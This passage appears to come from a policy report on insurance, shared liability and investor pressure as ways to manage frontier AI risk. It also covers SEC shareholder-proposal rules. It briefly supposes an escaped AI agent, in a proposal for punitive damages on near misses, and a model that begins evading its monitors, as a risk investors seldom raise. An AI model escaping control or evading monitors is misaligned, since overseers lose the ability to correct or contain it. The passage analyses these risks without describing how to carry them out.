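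There are so few frontier developers that a large private market for audits may be unnecessary. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that private assessors would have to start almost from nothing, and that a government team could be faster and more independent for roughly five frontier developers. A hundred or so evaluators would be a small agency. Private verifiers make more sense for the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models, because no government could do all that testing itself.

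## Insurance and shared liability for AI losses

An insurer pays when an unsafe AI system it covers causes an accident, while an auditor who approved the system rarely does. Insurers therefore have a reason to check their customers carefully and charge careless ones more. But many have so far responded to AI by seeking permission to exclude it from their policies, and the worst disasters would cost far more than insurers could pay.

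### How an insurer can make a customer safer

When a hospital wants cover for an AI agent that orders medical tests, the insurer can require a doctor to approve each order, send testers to look for faults, and refuse cover if they find too many. It can also charge less if the hospital takes precautions. If the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year. If a doctor's approval cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected payment falls to $25,000, and the insurer can offer a discount of up to $75,000. The hospital could make these estimates itself, but an insurer with hundreds of similar customers has much better data.

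Insurance can also make customers less careful because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers bear part of each loss and by refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's conditions.

Insurance has a mixed record of reducing risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that might start fires, and how pooled malpractice claims helped anaesthetists develop safer methods. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that commercial landlords have replaced roofs to get cheaper cover. Cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI, is less encouraging. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,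 cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance more attacks.

### AI cover and AI exclusions

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification, as Fortune (2025) reported. It offers each customer up to $50 million of cover if an auditor certifies the customer's AI agent against the AIUC-1 standard. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

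Tying insurance cover to an audit gives customers a reason to pass the audit and gives whoever pays the claims a reason to keep it strict. The incentive to keep it strict is weaker when the firm that sells the policy does not bear the losses. Armilla, for example, offers up to $25 million of cover against AI errors as an agent for two insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, so those insurers lose money first if Armilla's checks are too lenient.

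Other products cover narrower risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AXA XL covers some losses of companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not of companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers were specialising in different dangers. The paper relied largely on public descriptions, so it probably overstates how much insurers would pay.

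Most cover for AI losses is still accidental. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have not priced this risk, and many are now trying to remove it from their policies. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy. More than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests.

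W.R. Berkley wrote a still broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if someone suing it merely alleged that AI was involved.

Filing an exclusion does not oblige an insurer to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. A drafter of the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries are exaggerated because they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Meanwhile, an insurer that excludes AI losses has no financial reason to inspect AI systems.

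AI developers can buy little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic's filing warns investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

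### Why pooling fails when losses come together

Insurance works because an insurer's average loss per policy is much more predictable than the loss on any single policy. Let each of *n* policies have a loss with variance σ², a measure of how widely the loss varies from year to year, and let ρ be the correlation between any two policies. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by *n*²:

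[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If each policy's loss has variance σ² and any two losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss across n policies is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. With 1,000 policies, this is 0.001σ² if losses are independent, but about 0.101σ² if the correlation is only 0.1. Selling more policies shrinks the second term towards zero but does not reduce ρσ².

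The effect on prices can be large. Suppose each policy has an expected loss of $10,000 and a standard deviation (σ) of $100,000. An insurer with 1,000 policies wants reserves equal to two standard deviations of its average loss, and its investors want a 10% return on those reserves.

| | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average loss | $3,160 | $31,800 |
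| Reserves per policy | $6,300 | $63,500 |
| Premium, before running costs | $10,630 | $16,350 |

If the insurer sells 10,000 policies instead, the reserves per policy fall to $2,000 with independent losses but stay above $63,000 with correlated ones. Even the larger reserves may be too small, because correlated losses tend to produce a few extremely bad years.

AI losses are likely to be correlated. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and even models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues consider correlated losses the most clearly new to insurers of the threats they examined.

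Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the model. That would keep insurers solvent but remove cover for the kind of systemic risk that no customer can control.

### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. But a developer still has too little reason to prevent damage larger than its assets, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest.

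Because a developer can lose no more than its assets, it has especially little financial reason to limit damage beyond that amount. For example, a developer with $100 billion in assets might be able to install a shutdown system that would limit a disaster's damage to $200 billion instead of $1 trillion. The system would save the public $800 billion, but the developer would lose its $100 billion either way, so it has no financial reason to install it. It also has no financial reason to buy insurance for damage beyond its assets, because it would be paying premiums that protect only the victims.

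Governments can require companies to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental liabilities. Small producers' environmental records improved, and much of their output moved to larger companies with better records. For AI, the article favours compulsory cover for catastrophes only, from a specialist insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It argues against letting developers rely on captives (insurers owned by the company they insure), because the risk would stay with the same company. The article's author works at AIUC, which could gain business from such a rule.

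Compulsory insurance would lead to inspections, but it would not cover losses that exceed a large developer's assets. Trout and colleagues think a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and the developer in the example can already pay $100 billion.

### Making the rest of the industry pay

Friedman (2025), in the Lawfare article *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the law should make the other developers pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. A formula might estimate that risk from computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

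Friedman's scheme is modeled on American state insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer goes bankrupt, the association pays its policyholders' claims, usually up to a limit, with money from the surviving insurers. Friedman's scheme would also normally start only when the company responsible has nothing left, so that the company's own assets are at risk first.

Friedman also considers a lower trigger, such as a fixed sum, because bankruptcy might destroy useful safety work or pass a developer's technology to a less careful owner. A lower trigger would weaken the developer's incentives, since the developer with $100 billion would have only half as much to lose if the others began paying at $50 billion. Friedman suggests treating their payments as loans to the developer.

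Under shared liability, developers would have a reason to watch each other because each could end up paying for another's accident. Suppose one of five developers has $100 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $400 billion in damage. The other four would owe the remaining $300 billion, an expected cost of $300 million a year. Inspections that halved the chance of an accident would save the four companies $150 million a year. If they split the liability 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would save $60 million, $45 million, $30 million and $15 million respectively.

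If the inspections cost $70 million a year, they are well worth buying, but no company would pay for them alone, so monitoring is another collective action problem. Friedman suggests that developers could form mutuals, as many large American law firms have, and offer cheaper or broader cover to members that meet higher safety standards. A mutual could spread the cost of inspections among its members and employ inspectors who do not work for a rival.

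Experience with guaranty associations gives some reason to doubt that companies sharing liability will monitor each other well. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that shareholder-owned insurers took more investment risk after states created guaranty funds, while mutuals did not. If surviving insurers monitored their rivals, they did not do it well enough to prevent this. Five AI developers would each have more at stake than one insurer among hundreds, so they might monitor better, but nobody has tested that.

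### How nuclear operators share liability

American nuclear operators already share liability for harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Trout and colleagues describe, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. All the country's reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion, which they pay only after an accident. The government backs both layers.

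Unlike Friedman's proposal, the act limits what each operator can owe and sets the same maximum for every reactor, whether its operator is careful or not. Careless operators face more pressure from the industry's inspection body, INPO, and its property insurer, NEIL, than from the act.

No accident has drawn on the second layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million, all from the first layer. The act helped persuade utilities to build reactors and private insurers to cover them, but it is still untested whether companies would pay billions of dollars for a competitor's mistake.

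CSIS points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies. Courts would have to decide which losses the model caused and whether they counted as one event. Such disputes can last for years. Merck and its insurers argued over a $1.4 billion claim from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack until they settled in January 2024.

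### Objections to pooling AI losses

Insurers have little data on losses from AI. CSIS notes that false content from AI has cost companies anything from 812 Canadian dollars, for an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, to $25 million, for a deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup. Claims data also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, and they want insurers to price cover from fresh tests instead. That could work for ordinary errors, which testers can provoke many times, but it works poorly for catastrophes. If experts disagree about whether a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover is between $1 million and $10 million.

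Friedman's scheme doesn't require anyone to set that premium because companies pay only after a disaster, but it still needs a formula for dividing the bill among them. The suggested formula bases each company's share mostly on its size. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same share, and a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one. Regulators could lower a company's share if it does well in independent audits, though this would give companies another reason to look for lenient auditors.

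A pool of five or six developers also spreads risk badly. If five members have independent losses, the variance of their average loss is 20% of the variance of a single member's loss. If the correlation is 0.5, because the same attack works on several of their models, it is 60%. A catastrophe would probably also reduce the value of every AI company when payment was due, so the survivors might be unable to pay. The United States also could not easily collect from a Chinese developer, whose models might cause the same harm.

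Some disasters would cost more than any fund could pay. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima nuclear accident would cost about $190 billion, and the first two layers of American nuclear coverage would pay only 7% of that. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Even if AI developers could raise $3 trillion between them after a similar disaster, they would cover less than a fifth of the cost, and taxpayers and victims would bear the rest. A government that promised in advance to pay could at least demand security standards in return, as Trout and colleagues suggest, but the promise might also make developers less careful.

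The threat of having to pay damages cannot deter human extinction, because no payment could compensate for it afterwards. Trout and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to make developers pay for near misses instead. If an escaped AI agent did $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $500 billion, a court could add $50 million in punitive damages. The court would have to guess the odds, and an estimate ten times too high would make the punitive damages ten times too large. But the developer could afford to pay them, and would have to do so while it still had time to change its safeguards.

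## Investors acting together on AI risk

If an AI accident costs more than the developer and its insurers can pay, much of the remaining loss falls on other companies, and therefore on the universal owners that hold their shares. These investors can usually vote at listed AI companies too. So far they have used this influence mainly to obtain information. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can outvote them.

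### Why a fund may oppose a profitable shortcut

Suppose a universal owner holds 1% of every listed company. One of these companies, an AI developer, skips several months of security testing and gains $10 billion in value by reaching customers early. Criminals then use the untested model to break into other listed companies, which lose $30 billion. The owner gains $100 million on its AI shares and loses $300 million on the others, so the shortcut costs it $200 million.

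An investor with different holdings might want the developer to take the shortcut. A technology fund that owned 5% of the developer and 1% of everything else would gain $500 million and lose $300 million. It would break even if it owned 3% of the developer. A founder whose wealth is nearly all in the developer's shares would gain from almost any shortcut that raised the share price.

Even the universal owner would gain from the shortcut if $22 billion of the damage fell on households, governments and public hospitals. It would lose $80 million on its other shares but still come out $20 million ahead, even though the shortcut would cost society three times what the developer earned. Job losses could have a similar effect, because replacing workers with AI may raise companies' profits while hurting the people whose pensions the fund manages.

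Even a fund that would lose from the shortcut may leave it to others to campaign against it. A campaign that costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of stopping the shortcut is worth $20 million to the fund. But the fund would gain just as much if somebody else paid for it. Coalitions partly solve this problem. If ten funds split the cost equally, each pays $500,000.

### From a meeting to a vote

Suppose twenty pension funds want Alphabet, Google's parent company, to let independent auditors examine its AI models. They would usually first agree on written expectations, so that Alphabet does not receive twenty different requests. One or two lead investors would then meet the company on the group's behalf.

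If the meetings achieved nothing, the funds could file a resolution, a request that the company prints in its voting papers for all shareholders to vote on. Under the current Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, an investor can file one after holding $25,000 of shares for a year or $2,000 for three years. Resolutions are not legally binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). Investors often withdraw a resolution in return for a concession. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, withdrew requests for reports on AI use at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both (Makinde and Lee, *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*).

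Votes against directors put more pressure on a board because its members could lose their seats. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) quotes two pension funds' policies on such votes. San Francisco's fund for public employees may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to the company's shareholders. In the example of the shortcut, the developer's shareholders gained, so this policy would not apply. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, considers voting against the responsible director where there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance, so its policy would cover harm to outsiders.

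Investors can also lobby governments for rules that bind every developer. This approach suits a universal owner best because none of the companies it owns would lose ground to a less careful rival. It is also the approach investors have used least on AI, with only joint statements and a submission to the United Nations on digital policy.

### What the coalitions ask for

The largest investor coalition on AI is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance set up in 2022. By November 2025 it had 64 investors, who managed $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups. According to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), members ask technology companies for four things:

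- published principles for developing, using or buying AI
- strong oversight of AI, including by the company's leadership
- an account of how the company applies its principles to particular products
- assessments of AI's effects on human rights, especially in high-risk uses.

In its first phase, the coalition asked 44 companies only for principles, and 19 of them published their first set within about a year and a half. Some told the coalition privately that investors had prompted or hastened the decision. That is reasonable evidence of influence, but nobody compared the 44 with similar companies that investors had not approached. The release of ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch also gave every technology company a reason to say something about AI.

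Companies have been slower to explain how they apply their principles. Of the 200 companies the Alliance assesses, 52 had principles in September 2023 and 71 had them a year later. The share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, although the number must have risen from about 31 to about 38. Public assessments of AI's effects on human rights remained rare and often left out the results.

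The companies that matter most for frontier AI were the hardest to reach. By November 2025, 52 of 76 companies had responded in some way and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively engaging. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta were not, and neither was Nvidia.

Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, has a broader membership and makes milder requests. Abrams, who leads PRI's work on human rights, social and governance issues, advises investors to start by asking which AI systems a company uses, who on the board oversees them and how staff report problems. These are sensible questions for companies that have not thought about AI. Abrams cites a study of more than 3,000 listed American companies in which only about 8% disclosed any board oversight of AI.

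Some PRI members have gone further on their own. Railpen's framework turns general principles into expectations about governance, risk management and disclosure. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset manager L&G have also published expectations that companies will assess risks to society as well as to the business, and use independent assessments and audits. If companies complied, investors would have better evidence than the companies' own statements.

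SHARE, a Canadian non-profit where Makinde and Lee work, negotiates with companies and files resolutions on behalf of investors. Majority Action, an American campaign group, also files resolutions. Its February 2026 analysis found that none of the 25 largest American asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies. Even so, American pension funds were more active than asset managers. The California State Teachers' Retirement System, for example, spoke to 18 companies about AI's effects on their workers. European investors were the most active, partly because their laws more clearly allow them to consider social harm.

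In these requests, investors mostly ask about discrimination, privacy, misinformation, jobs and energy, which affect many companies and resemble issues that investors' own staff already handle. They have seldom asked what a developer would do if a model could help someone make a virus or began to evade its monitors, though such dangers led AI executives to call for a slowdown. A universal owner would probably lose more from those dangers than from a flawed privacy policy.

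### How shareholders have voted

The table shows the main AI resolutions at four companies since 2024. Its figures come from Makinde and Lee, Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A dash in the support column means that only the independent vote is given. Figures marked "about" are estimates.

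| Company and year | Topic | Support | Support without insiders | Related company action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024 | AI misinformation | – | 45.7% | None known |
| Alphabet 2025 | Human rights and AI-targeted advertising | 14.3% | 37.7% | None known |
| Alphabet 2026 | Data used to train AI | 12.2% | About 38% | None known |
| Alphabet 2026 | AI misinformation | 9.3% | About 29% | None known |
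| Alphabet 2026 | Climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | About 23% | None known |
| Alphabet 2026 | Oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% | About 12% | Created a risk committee before the vote |
| Alphabet 2026 | Water use by AI | 1.5% | About 5% | None known |
| Amazon 2025 | Climate goals and data centres | 20.1% | Founder cannot outvote others | None known |
| Amazon 2026 | Climate goals and data centres | 18.4% | Founder cannot outvote others | None known |
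| Meta 2024 | AI misinformation | – | 53.6% | None known |
| Meta 2025 | Data used to train AI | 9.9% | About 29% | None known |
| Meta 2026 | Data used to train AI | 10.2% | About 30% | None known |
| Meta 2026 | Climate goals and data centres | 6.9% | About 20% | None known |
| Microsoft (filed 2024) | AI misinformation | 21% | No controlling founder | None known |
| Microsoft 2025 | Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Over 26% | No controlling founder | Cut off some services before the vote |
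| Microsoft 2026 | Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Vote due on 8 December | No controlling founder | – |

The Meta estimates for 2025 and 2026 assume that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, voted all his shares against the resolutions. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that he controlled 60.8% of the available votes in 2026 and that just over 92% were cast. Support of 10.2% among votes cast therefore equals about 9.4% of available votes. Other shareholders cast about 31% of available votes, so roughly 30% of their votes were in favour. The Alphabet estimates for 2026 rest on a similar assumption and would be too high if any insiders had voted for a resolution.

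Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, calculated that average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Much of the fall since 2025 reflects a change in which resolutions came to a vote. Support for Meta's data resolution rose slightly from 2025 to 2026, and support for Amazon's climate resolution fell by less than two percentage points. Some of the new resolutions were unpopular, including one requesting a workers' council on AI at Amazon, which received almost no votes. The decline in interest is clearer for misinformation. Support from independent shareholders for a resolution on the subject at Alphabet dropped from 45.7% in 2024 to about 29% in 2026, although different investors filed the two resolutions.

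Most shareholders also seem unwilling to tell a board how to organise itself. At Alphabet, a proposal for a report on AI data won more than three times as many votes as a proposal to give the audit committee responsibility for AI. Glass Lewis suggests investors thought the audit committee already had too much to do.

### Information or a change of behaviour

A vote can succeed without a majority if the company changes its behavior to avoid embarrassment. Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the resolution on the audit committee. The new committee met once that year. Investors may have influenced its creation, but there is no public sign that the committee has delayed or changed an AI product.

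SHARE has won similar changes at smaller companies. After talks with SHARE, the Canadian software company Open Text gave its audit committee explicit responsibility for AI risks. Lightspeed changed two committees' charters, and Kinaxis and Cognizant strengthened their commitments on AI and human rights. These companies mostly build on AI models rather than train frontier ones. The changes make it easier to hold a director responsible later, but a company can amend a charter without testing any more models.

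Microsoft is the best example of a company changing its behaviour, though investors can claim only part of the credit. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Shareholders had already filed a resolution about such misuse, but Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting. More than 26% of votes supported the resolution in December. The investors who filed it again for 2026 own over $300 million of shares, or about 0.01% of the company, up from $80 million the year before.

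Research outside AI shows that investors can sometimes change how companies operate, not just their paperwork. In 2014 New York City's pension funds asked 75 companies to let shareholders nominate directors. S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma found that plants owned by the companies targeted over their environmental records then cut toxic releases compared with other plants. The threat to directors' seats may have mattered more than the request. Researchers could measure pollution at each plant, which is much easier than measuring whether an AI developer has become more careful with its models.

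### Founders who can outvote everyone else

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class C shares carry none, and Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares but has 58.9% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about 53% of the votes. In 2026, about 96% of the votes outside Class B supported giving every share one vote, but the resolution failed with only 31% of the total vote.

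Founder control can also keep a resolution that is popular with outside shareholders off later ballots. Under the SEC's current rule, a company can leave out a repeated resolution if its latest support was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two votes or 25% after three or more. On the turnout used for Meta above, almost three-quarters of outside shareholders would have to support a resolution for it to reach 25%. Alphabet and Meta have each held two votes on AI data, with support below 15% both times, so they could refuse another vote even though roughly a third of outside votes were in favour.

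Investors have even less influence over developers that are not yet listed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' planned share sales would not quickly give ordinary investors much power. Somebody who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day would have to wait a year before filing a shareholder resolution. Anthropic also has a trust that can appoint most of its board, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. These arrangements are meant to protect the companies' missions from shareholders who want quick profits, but they would also limit the influence of shareholders who want more caution.

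Investors may be able to influence OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly, through the listed companies that own stakes in them. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic. Microsoft's shareholders could vote to ask the company what it knows about OpenAI's safeguards and what it would do if they failed, and Microsoft has no founder who can block the vote.

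Investors can also put some pressure on Chinese developers. Zhipu, which released GLM-5.3, has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. But foreign shareholders are unlikely to persuade it to withhold a model that the Chinese government wants.

### Profits from rapid growth

Investors make money from the technology they might want to slow down. Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutions, managing more than $17 trillion, in which 96% said they were actively investing in AI. If AI companies make up 30% of a fund and a slowdown cuts their value by 10%, the fund immediately loses 3%. Suppose a disaster would halve the fund's value. The slowdown offsets the 3% loss only if it cuts the chance of that disaster by at least six percentage points. An investor who thinks the chance of the disaster is only 2% would oppose the slowdown on financial grounds.

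By these numbers, cheaper measures such as outside audits are a better choice than slowing down. But the numbers leave out human deaths, which matter to a pension fund's members but don't appear in its accounts unless they affect share prices.

Asset managers have a weaker incentive to act than the savers they work for. An index fund copies the market, and its manager might charge 0.05% of assets a year. When the shortcut costs savers $200 million, the manager loses only $100,000 a year in fees. The manager also gains no customers by running a campaign, because a rival index fund with the same shares would benefit equally. A pension fund that invests for its own members bears the whole loss, which may help explain why American pension funds do more about AI than asset managers do.

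The managers' small teams are consistent with this calculation. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst reported in 2019 that 45 people at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street handled voting and engagement with companies, though each firm held shares in more than 11,000 companies worldwide. The teams have grown since but still cannot study many companies closely. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have said they will use internal AI systems instead of outside advisers for voting decisions. Majority Action warns that systems trained on conventional financial measures and past votes may overlook risks to the whole economy. If such a system decided how to vote on a proposal for an AI audit, its developer could have an interest in the result.

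### New rules on resolutions and meetings

American regulators have made it harder for investors to act. Until November 2025, a company that wanted to leave a resolution off the ballot usually asked SEC staff whether they agreed that it could. The staff then stopped answering most of these requests. In 2025, according to Glass Lewis, Amazon tried to exclude twelve resolutions on various topics. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, investors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Across the market, investors filed about 789 resolutions, down from 951 a year earlier, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

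On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish its resolution rule. The SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency, intrudes on state law, and may have discouraged states from writing their own rules. But no state currently makes companies publish resolutions, as Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* points out. If the rule were abolished and states did not act, company boards could decide what shareholders may vote on.

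Investors can present a resolution at the meeting even if the company has left it out of its papers. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would also let management use absent shareholders' votes against such a resolution unless those shareholders had opted out. A small investor who returned the voting form without noticing the opt-out box might help defeat a resolution for an AI audit they would have supported. The SEC also wants to end the public notices in which large investors explain how they think others should vote. The investors behind the Microsoft resolution used one of these notices in October.

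The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per resolution. In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments for people lobbying Congress against the change, McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC put no value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie cites a study in which share prices rose 1.3% when a corporate governance proposal passed. That supports keeping a route for governance proposals but is weak evidence about AI resolutions, which seek different changes and rarely come close to passing. The better argument for allowing AI resolutions is that they cost little and show the board how many shareholders are worried.

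The public comment period ended on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before most companies hold their 2027 meetings. Companies may still allow shareholder resolutions voluntarily, and Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). But the boards most willing to allow them are probably the ones that least need pressure from shareholders.

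Private meetings have become riskier too. An investor that owns more than 5% of a company's voting shares must report this to the SEC, but a passive investor can use a much simpler form. *Making Sure Newly Cautious Shareholders Get the Information They Want*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that in February 2025 SEC staff withdrew guidance that had let investors discuss social and governance issues without normally losing access to the simpler form. BlackRock, which owns about 6% of Alphabet's Class A shares, can still say that it favours outside audits, but it would risk its passive status by adding that it will vote against directors until Alphabet agrees. Joint action is also risky because the law can treat investors who agree on how to vote as a single holder, so six funds with 1% each could together cross the 5% line.

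After the change, some large investors cancelled meetings with companies, then resumed them more cautiously. BlackRock told Bloomberg that it now starts each meeting by highlighting its role as a "passive" investor, ESG Dive reported. Companies that hear this know BlackRock is unlikely to follow a request with a threat.

### The coal lawsuit and Climate Action 100+

Antitrust law creates a further risk for investors who press several competitors at once. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production and had thereby raised energy prices. The firms denied this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission supported the states' legal argument, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed.

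The states' evidence included the managers' membership in climate coalitions such as Climate Action 100+, an investor group that began in 2017 to ask the largest corporate emitters to cut emissions, improve board oversight and disclose more. In 2023 the group put more weight on whether companies carried out their plans. JPMorgan's asset management arm and State Street left in February 2024, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. Pimco, Invesco and Goldman Sachs' asset management arm also left that year. State Street said the group's new requirements conflicted with its independent approach to voting and meetings. The managers were also under political attack, so the new requirements may have been only part of the reason.

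In 2024, the coalition on ethical AI similarly shifted from asking companies for principles to asking how they apply them. It kept growing, from 32 investors at launch to 64. Its members are mostly European, which protects them from some of the political pressure, and it has not asked any company to produce less.

That difference matters in law. Asking OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hire independent auditors would not directly limit what they sell. If a coalition of investors asked all three to release models more slowly, the request would look much like the alleged coal scheme, and the Sherman Act has no general exception for good motives. The universal owner's argument adds to the legal risk, because it gives a shareholder in several competitors a reason to want each of them to compete less. Investors who want slower releases would be legally safer lobbying for a law.

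BlackRock's experience in Texas shows how political incentives can favour growth. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the company won back the state's Republican leaders, who had once blacklisted it, while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

### Should fund managers set public policy?

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still object to investors deciding what to do about it. BlackRock votes shares bought with other people's savings, and those people disagree about AI. Voters did not elect its executives and cannot remove them. If three or four asset managers could set the pace of AI development, they would have a power that democracies normally give to legislatures.

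Universal owners also count harm in proportion to the shares they hold. The richest tenth of American households own roughly 90% of household-owned shares, so a policy that served shareholders perfectly could ignore most of the population. It could even harm customers, because a fund that owned every developer would gain if they all raised their prices, provided its other companies did not lose more from the higher costs.

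This objection is strong when investors try to choose the speed of AI development, but much weaker when they ask for an audit. Owners have long been entitled to check what a company's executives tell them, and an audit leaves the decision about acceptable risk to somebody else. An asset manager that holds 6% of a company also can't avoid influencing it, since supporting the board by default is a choice too. Some asset managers now let clients choose how to vote their shares, which partly answers the objection but also splits up the votes that gave the manager influence.

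### Private financiers

Investors who fund a developer before it goes public can have much more influence than shareholders in a listed company, because the developer may need billions of dollars from them for computing power. They can ask for a board seat, the right to see audit reports, or staged funding that depends on safety tests. They can also refuse to invest, which costs a developer more than the sale of existing shares does.

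Investors have used this power at OpenAI, but mainly to protect their investment. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and other backers pressed for his return. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that reportedly let them ask for their money back if it did not become a for-profit company within two years. OpenAI restructured a year later, though its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the board.

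Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without taking board seats. This left the company freer to put safety before profit, but the investors also gave up a way to insist that it do so. No investor in a frontier developer is publicly known to have made its funding conditional on an outside audit or a safety test.

Competition among investors is a likely reason. When many funds want to invest in Anthropic, it can turn down one that demands an audit and accept one that doesn't, much as a company can choose a lenient auditor. Ten large backers could solve this by all insisting on the same audit, though that agreement could also raise antitrust concerns.

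The planned share sales give investors another opportunity. Before a company goes public, its executives meet large funds to find out how much they would pay. A fund could say then that it will buy shares only if independent evaluators keep their access. Pension funds and active managers can make that threat credibly, but index funds can't, because they have to buy the shares once the company joins the index, whatever its safety record.
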